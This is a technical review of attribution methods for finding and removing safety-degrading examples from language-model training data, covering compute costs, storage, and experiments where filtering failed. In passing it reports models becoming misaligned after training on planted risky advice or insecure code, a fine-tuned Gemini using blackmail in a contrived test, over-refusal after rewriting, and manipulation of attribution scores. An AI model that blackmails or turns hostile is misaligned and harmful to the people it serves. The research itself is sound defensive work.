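Results on the insecure-code data give some reason for caution about using very small models. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients with five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, none of which had trained on the insecure code. The ROC-AUC was close to chance, at 0.507, with 0.5 billion parameters. It rose to 0.590 with 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 with 32 billion.

All five scores are low, so they are weak evidence for choosing any particular size. Linking code to hostile answers is also an unusually hard task. For SafeTulu, a 0.6B model was enough. A developer could score a sample of the data with a smaller and a larger model, then use the larger one on the rest only if it ranks known unsafe examples noticeably better.

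### Measured running times

Reddy and colleagues computed SimpleLoRIF's gradient vectors for all 939,343 Tulu 3 examples in 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. That is about 8 GPU-hours, or $20 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

This is longer than the time estimated from the operation count. An H100 sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for large models, would compute full gradients of a 0.6B-parameter model for the million examples above in 1.25 hours. Small models often leave much of a GPU idle, and compressing the gradients also takes time. Operation counts are therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting how much a run will cost.

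The *DATE-LM* researchers timed several gradient methods on their safety datasets of about 10,000 examples. The table gives the hours on one A6000, a slower GPU than the H100:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product or cosine similarity | 0.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| LESS | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| DataInf (curvature) | 1 | 10 | not run |
| EKFAC (curvature) | 4 | 12 | not run |

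Cosine similarity takes no longer than the dot product because nearly all the time goes into computing the gradients. LESS adds about an hour in each case. The curvature methods can take far longer, and neither could handle the 8B model in this setup. DataInf took ten times as long on Llama as on Pythia, although the models are similar in size, so parameter counts alone don't reliably predict how long these methods take.

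Scoring 10,000 examples with the 8B model takes 8 GPU-hours, so scoring a million would take about 800. SimpleLoRIF took about 8 GPU-hours to score almost a million examples, but it used faster GPUs and a model 13 times smaller, and it ran only part of the backward pass.

### Does a probe cost a tenth as much?

Goodfire states that its hidden-state ranking of the OLMo 2 preference data cost a tenth as much as the alternatives "once the probe is trained". These are the costs of ranking all 378,341 pairs:

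| Method | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (probe) | 12 | $30 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 128 | $320 |
| LLM judge (GPT-5-mini) | none, paid per use | $500 |

The researchers also ran the probe on an RTX 4090, a GPU sold for home computers, in 36 hours for about $10.

Much of the gap between the probe and LESS probably comes from how LESS was set up. A LoRA was trained for four epochs, and the scores from several checkpoints were averaged. If one checkpoint was used per epoch, the gradients took 4 × 4N = 16N operations per token, eight times the probe's 2N. With a single checkpoint, LESS would have needed much less compute, but its ranking might have been worse.

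The phrase "once the probe is trained" leaves out the large expense of preparing the probe's training data. To find 150 suitable requests, Goodfire generated 3.2 million responses (8,000 prompts in two forms, with 100 responses to each from two models), and GPT-5-mini rated them for toxicity. Using the same judge to rank the preference data cost $500 for about 757,000 responses. At that price per response, the ratings for the probe would cost about $2,100, not including the GPU time to generate the text.

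The judge may have been the cheapest method overall for a single search of one dataset, because it needed only a short instruction. LESS used the same 150 requests as the probe, so it shares the cost of preparing them. By this estimate, the probe would become cheaper than the judge after about five datasets of the same size. A developer who already has a collection of bad outputs could skip most of that preparation and benefit from the first search.

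### Storage

At 2 bytes per parameter, one example's gradient from an 8B model takes up 16 GB, and a million would take up 16 million GB. Compression makes storage manageable:

| Vector | Numbers per example | Size per example | A million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, 8B model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 16 million GB |
| Four blocks, projected | 28,672 | 115 KB | 115 GB |
| LESS | 8,192 | 33 KB | 33 GB |
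| Hidden state, one layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16 KB | 16 GB |
| Four blocks, projected and factorised | 1,792 | 7 KB | 7 GB |

The compressed sizes assume 4 bytes per number. The rows for four blocks assume seven linear layers per block and, as in SimpleLoRIF, 1,024 numbers per layer before factorisation and 64 after. Any of the compressed sets would fit on an ordinary disk.

Reading the stored vectors can take longer than comparing them if a developer keeps larger projections for accuracy. Li and colleagues compared 1,000 queries with 233,000 training examples using LoGRA, which stores the projected gradients without factorising them. This took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. Factorising the gradients cut the time to 11 seconds, and using a form of the curvature correction that needs less computation cut it to 7.

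That is a 30-fold improvement at the same projection size, but factorisation makes the scores less accurate. When Li and colleagues used larger projections to restore similar accuracy, LoRIF was 1.3 to 20 times faster than LoGRA and needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage.

The curvature correction needs additional memory. One layer of GPT-2, a very small model, has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. If a method projects the layer's gradient down to a sixteenth of its original size, 147,456 numbers remain, and the curvature matrix has that many rows and columns. At 4 bytes per entry, the matrix takes up 87 GB for this layer alone. LoRIF stores only the most important directions, and 1,000 of them would take up 0.6 GB. SimpleLoRIF leaves curvature out, so it doesn't need this memory.

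### One-off and repeated costs

Once the vectors are stored, later searches take very little compute. Comparing a new target vector of 8,192 numbers with a million stored ones takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, whereas rereading the data with an 8B classifier takes 8 × 10¹⁸. If users report a new kind of harm, the developer can compute vectors for a few examples of it and re-rank the dataset almost at once.

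Classifiers have no equivalent shortcut and must be rerun on the whole dataset whenever the policy changes. Those with fixed categories also need new labels and more training before the rerun, unlike those that take a written policy as input.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that a team building a medical assistant could use their published data to remove only the Tulu 3 examples whose nearest harmful response is labeled "Endangering Public Health". The team would not need to compute any new gradients.

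Stored vectors can be compared only with vectors from the same model, layers and projection, so a developer who saved layer 20 and later wants layer 13 must process the data again. A newer model may also respond differently to the same examples, although the SafeTulu results suggest that scores from one model can remain useful for another.

Retraining to test the filter can take far more compute than scoring. Reddy and colleagues list training settings of 2,297 steps, each with 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 600 million tokens in total. For an 8B model, that is about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, 16 times the estimate for scoring a million examples with full gradients from a 0.6B model. They trained three times on each of five versions of the dataset, so if the same settings applied, the 8B comparison alone took about 240 times as much compute as scoring.

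### Pretraining data

Pretraining uses so much text that even one forward pass over it takes a lot of compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9B-parameter models, which trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter used less than 1% of the training compute.

Filtering in two stages kept the compute low. A keyword search first cleared the 91.58% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two terms from a list. A small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, then classified the rest, using 0.83% of the training compute. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training the classifier also required a one-off set of 198,184 labelled documents.

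The same operation counts give a rough idea of what other filters would cost on those 550 billion tokens:

| Filter | Share of training compute |
|---|---|
| Full gradients from the 6.9B model | 100% |
| 8B classifier on every document | 39% |
| Full gradients from a 0.6B model | 9% |
| Keywords, then ModernBERT (reported) | under 1% |

Computing a model's full gradients for every document takes as much compute as training on them once. Adding a keyword stage would also reduce the compute needed here. If the remaining 8.42% of documents held 8.42% of the tokens, computing gradients for them with a 0.6B-parameter model would take about 0.7% of the training compute, close to what O'Brien and colleagues used for their classifier. But keywords suit a subject with its own vocabulary, such as virology. Most safety-degrading examples would contain none of the listed terms, so attribution would never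 score them and they would stay in the training data.

It is unclear whether any developer has run an attribution filter for unsafe data on a full pretraining corpus. SafeTulu and the OLMo 2 experiment each started from fewer than a million examples, and the largest LoRIF run covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples with a 70B model. TrackStar (Chang et al., 2024) applies gradient attribution to pretraining, but it does so to trace facts rather than to find unsafe examples.

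*DATE-LM* used attribution to choose useful pretraining data, keeping a tenth of a sample of one million web texts of 2,048 tokens each. Scoring the texts by gradients and then training took 11 times as much compute as training alone, compared with 4.3 times when scoring by hidden states and 1.07 times when using a classifier that rates educational value.

MATES, another method in the comparison, needed only 1.13 times as much. For some of the data, it measures how one training step on each example changes the loss on a reference set, then trains a small model to predict that change for the rest. Averaged over seven general tests, the models trained on its selections scored within 0.2 percentage points of those trained on the gradient selections. A developer could try the same approach with harmful answers as the reference set, but the small model would then have to recognise safety-degrading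 examples from their text, which classifiers have struggled to do.

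## When filtering by attribution fails

Removing the highest-ranked examples made models safer in the SafeTulu and OLMo 2 experiments, but in other experiments it worked no better than removing examples at random. Sometimes the ranking is poor, and sometimes it finds the right kind of text but the model still learns the behaviour from the remaining data or already had it before training.

### Behaviour spread over the whole dataset

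The clearest negative result comes from Rosser and Lee, who published *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in July 2026. They studied OLMo 3 7B, starting from the version that exists before supervised fine-tuning. They trained a LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's public fine-tuning data, and picked seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the starting one:

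- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour, and an LLM judge scored the answers. They then ranked the training data for each behaviour with four kinds of method:

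- **EKFAC:** the gradient method with a curvature correction.
- **Probe:** a small classifier trained on the hidden states of synthetic responses that strongly showed or strongly lacked the behaviour.
- **Hidden-state shift:** a comparison, adapted from Goodfire's work, of how fine-tuning moved the hidden states of a training example and of prompts that elicit the behaviour.
- **LLM judge:** Gemini 3 Flash, which read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.

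Each filter removed the top 10% of one ranking. The same starting model was then retrained on the remaining data and compared with a model retrained after random removal. The filters clearly reduced only refusal. Removing the top 25% did not significantly beat random removal on most behaviours either.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so a filter that removed 10% of the data could have removed all of them. Yet the retrained model validated feelings just as often. Rosser and Lee do not report how many of these examples the filters removed. For this behaviour, they prompted their judge to ignore the topic and look for patterns such as deference and hedging. A word search of the removed data would show whether the filters had missed these examples.

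In one case, filtering appeared to work because the retraining had failed. Filtering with the probe reduced references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also scored like the starting model on every other behaviour and had hardly learned to act as an assistant. Developers can catch this by measuring unrelated behaviours and general answer quality after retraining.

Rosser and Lee also trained the starting model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold text and validation of feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase. When they added the examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal increased again. This is good evidence that refusal depends on an identifiable part of the data, while most of the other behaviours do not.

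A developer can run the same check before computing any attribution scores. If training on an apparently unrelated part of the data produces the behaviour, removing a few examples probably won't prevent it.

Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training examples, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. A reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce it. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, and warned that the replication might contain mistakes, so the result needs a more careful replication.

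### The test with planted data

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment. Each filter then removed 6,000 examples:

| Filter | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
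| EKFAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Hidden-state shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

The LLM judge did best and the probe came second. EKFAC removed more of the risky examples than the hidden-state shift did but left twice as much misalignment, so better detection again did not lead to better filtering.

This task was much easier than the main experiment. Half of the data was bad and easy to recognise, and each filter removed exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. A developer testing whether a filter can find rare causes would need to plant far fewer bad examples, such as 100 among 25,000, and use the same cut-off as in the real search.

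### Behaviour that the model already had

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for their main result. Every training example may contribute slightly to the behaviours, so that no small group is responsible. Alternatively, the starting model may already associate the behaviours with being an assistant, in which case any training that makes it act like an assistant will bring them out.

They lean towards the second explanation because OLMo 3 goes through "mid-training" before fine-tuning, on 100 billion tokens that include maths, code, reasoning, instructions and even Tulu 3. The starting model gave usable assistant answers only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the researchers' fine-tuning. When they made the starting model begin its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, its behaviour moved closer to that of the fine-tuned model. A substantial gap remained only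 for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same three behaviours that were weaker after training on code alone.

They also repeated the removal test for two behaviours with a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better there, particularly for validating feelings at the 10% cut-off. This only partly supports their explanation, because fine-tuning seems to have taught the mid-trained model to validate feelings, yet the filters still couldn't remove that behaviour.

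Testing the starting model first, with a prompt or opening words that make it act as an assistant, can show whether it already has the behaviour. If it does, the cause probably lies in earlier training.

A commenter on the post compared the result with "phantom transfer", in which a model acquires a preference, such as one for Catholicism, even after researchers remove every example that seems to express it. The commenter suspected that cues for a whole persona are spread through the text in ways people can't interpret. One author thought that an expert on Catholicism might instead notice a slight slant in every document. If so, a better judge could find the cause, but a filter might have to remove or rewrite nearly everything. The author also agreed with another commenter that the results don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

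The experiment was also limited because it used a LoRA and 1% of the fine-tuning data, and about half of the resulting model's answers were unusable. Filtering might work differently in a full training run.

### When other examples fill the gap

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar problem in Gemini 3 Flash. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data, paired with either the original responses or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. After training on Gemini's responses, the model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test. These behaviours did not persist after training on the original responses.

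The team then selected the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with the original ones removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The remaining Gemini responses were apparently enough to produce the behaviour unless the training data also included examples of the alternative.

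The researchers chose these prompts by content, so the experiment tests removal rather than attribution. But it helps explain why attribution can fail. Most attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a few examples. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever the data contains at least 1,000 examples of some kind, and the data has 5,000. Removing one of them wouldn't stop the behaviour, and neither would removing 3,000, even with a perfect ranking.

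When filtering fails to change a behaviour, removing progressively larger shares of the top-ranked examples and retraining each time can show why. If the behaviour stays level and then drops sharply, the ranking may have been right but the original cut-off too small. If the behaviour changes as it does when examples are removed at random, the ranking has added nothing. Rosser and Lee ran this test for the behaviour of presenting both sides, using the LLM judge, and the curves for ranked and random removal declined together.

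### Influential examples that do little when removed

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether the problem is how examples are selected or what researchers do with them afterwards. They took 64,000 examples from the version of Tulu 3 used for OLMo 2 and used EKFAC to select the 1,600 (2.5%) predicted to most strengthen a behaviour and the 1,600 predicted to most weaken it. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight in the loss, or kept its prompts and rewrote the responses.

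Their main behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The target set contained 300 such questions, each with a response that declined to answer. The table gives the share of unanswerable test questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced 1,600 responses with stock sentences that declined to answer:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to strengthen abstention | Examples predicted to weaken abstention |
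|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them worked better than rewriting random examples in all eight comparisons. Selecting 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 made rewriting more effective but did not make deletion reliable.

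Rewriting a training example can change a model more than deleting it, because deletion only removes the example's original effect, while rewriting also adds a new one. Suppose the original response pushes the model 0.1 units towards answering, and a refusal pushes it 1 unit the other way. Deleting the example shifts the model by 0.1 units, and replacing the response with the refusal shifts it by 1.1.

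Luo and colleagues found much the same pattern for safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. These are the scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer and the original data gave 84.1%:

| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Weight doubled | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
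| Rewritten as refusals | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Rewritten as agreement | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

Deleting the examples predicted to weaken refusal had the same effect as deleting those predicted to strengthen it, instead of making the model safer. A developer can check for this warning sign by removing equal numbers of examples from the two ends of the ranking in separate runs. The ranking of bad career advice by Paulo and colleagues passed this test, since the two removals had opposite effects.

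Rewriting training examples can have a large effect, but it can also worsen over-refusal. Rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal as refusals raised the safety score on another set of harmful requests, WildJailbreak, from 79.2% to 88.0%. It also cut the score on XSTest, which Luo and colleagues use to measure over-refusal, from 51.6% to 25.2%. Much of the large effect of rewriting examples as agreement comes from the new text, a stock promise to comply, which lowered the HarmBench score by 21 points even when placed at random positions.

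On OLMo 2 1B, EKFAC selected better examples for rewriting than any other attribution method tested. Most of the others, including gradient dot products and cosine similarity, performed much closer to random selection. Curvature may therefore be more useful for choosing examples to rewrite than the filtering experiments suggest.

### What the successful studies did differently

| Study | Behaviour | Training stage | Share removed | Result compared with random removal |
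|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Compliance with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction | DPO | 7.9% | 2.9% harmful responses, compared with 6.7% |
| Reddy and colleagues, Qwen 1.7B | Harmful answers under attack | Supervised fine-tuning | 20% | 37.0% attack success, compared with 52.0% |
| Rosser and Lee, planted data | Misalignment from risky advice | Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 0% to 12.2% misaligned answers, compared with 13.9% |
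| Rosser and Lee, OLMo 3 data | Seven assistant behaviours | Supervised fine-tuning | 10% and 25% | Little or no advantage, except for refusal |
| Luo and colleagues | Safety refusal | Early supervised fine-tuning | 2.5% | Similar results from both ends of the ranking |

All of these studies compared their filters with random removal, so the baseline can't explain why their results disagree. The amount removed can't fully explain it either, because Goodfire succeeded by removing 7.9%, while Rosser and Lee mostly failed with 25%.

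The target behaviour seems more important. The successful filters targeted harmful compliance or misalignment from planted data, and refusal was also the exception in Rosser and Lee's experiment. The stage of training may matter too, because DPO introduced the fault in Goodfire's study, whereas many of the habits Rosser and Lee studied were probably present before fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues' refusal result fits this pattern less well. Their cut may have been too small, since even removing 5% of Tulu 3 had no clear effect in Reddy and colleagues' experiments. But none of these studies varied the behaviour, stage and amount separately, so the explanation is uncertain.

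### Scores from the wrong model

Scoring with a small model saves compute, but its ranking may not suit the model the developer wants to train. The examples selected by He et al. carried over partly to other models, and SafeTulu worked for four models with scores from a 0.6B model. But in the insecure-code test, using Mistral's hostile answers as targets reversed the fine-tuned Qwen model's ranking.

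Reversing that ranking would raise the ROC-AUC from 0.247 to 0.753, but a developer without labels cannot know to reverse it. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the swap with versions of the two models not trained on insecure code, the ROC-AUC was close to chance, at 0.502 and 0.535. They suggest that the link between insecure code and hostile answers is more model-specific than a general weakening of refusals.

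Luo and colleagues compared the rankings from different models. OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B shared 41.5% of the examples predicted to strengthen abstention and 49.5% of those predicted to weaken it, whereas two random selections of 2.5% of the data would share about 2.5% of their examples. But 12.5% to 15.2% of the examples predicted to weaken abstention in Gemma were among those predicted to strengthen it in the other models. Rewriting the examples selected using OLMo 2 1B still generally worked better than rewriting random examples in the other three models, though the size of the effect varied.

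Before scoring the full dataset, a developer can test the small model on a few dozen known unsafe examples and closely matched safe ones. An ROC-AUC near or below 0.5 is a reason to stop. If the small model passes, the developer can rank a sample with both models and check how often the two rankings place an example at opposite ends.

### Harms that the targets don't cover

When a developer averages several kinds of harm into one target, the filter can miss harms unlike the average. Luo and colleagues' abstention experiments show how narrow a selection can be. Their targets came mainly from questions with no known answer and questions based on a false premise. Rewriting the selected examples increased abstention on both kinds, but on questions that lacked necessary context, it was often less effective than rewriting random examples.

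A single overall score can hide a filter's failure on one kind of harm. Suppose a developer plants 90 violent examples and 10 about fraud, and the filter finds 88 of the violent ones but only one about fraud. Overall recall is 89%, but recall for fraud is 10%. Measuring recall separately for each kind of harm reveals the gap, and the attack success rate after retraining can be broken down the same way. Tests on labelled examples can also expose a ranking that fails because it lacks safe anchors or because neutral text dominates the targets.

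Clustering the targets should help, and it also lets the developer see which cluster each removed example most resembles. However, Reddy and colleagues did not compare their clusters with a single average while keeping the rest of the method the same, so the benefit is unproven.

### Manipulated scores

People who supply training data can also manipulate its attribution scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed this for systems that use the scores to decide how much to pay data providers. For data from untrusted sources, a developer should also run a different kind of filter, such as a moderation classifier, and inspect examples on which the two filters strongly disagree.
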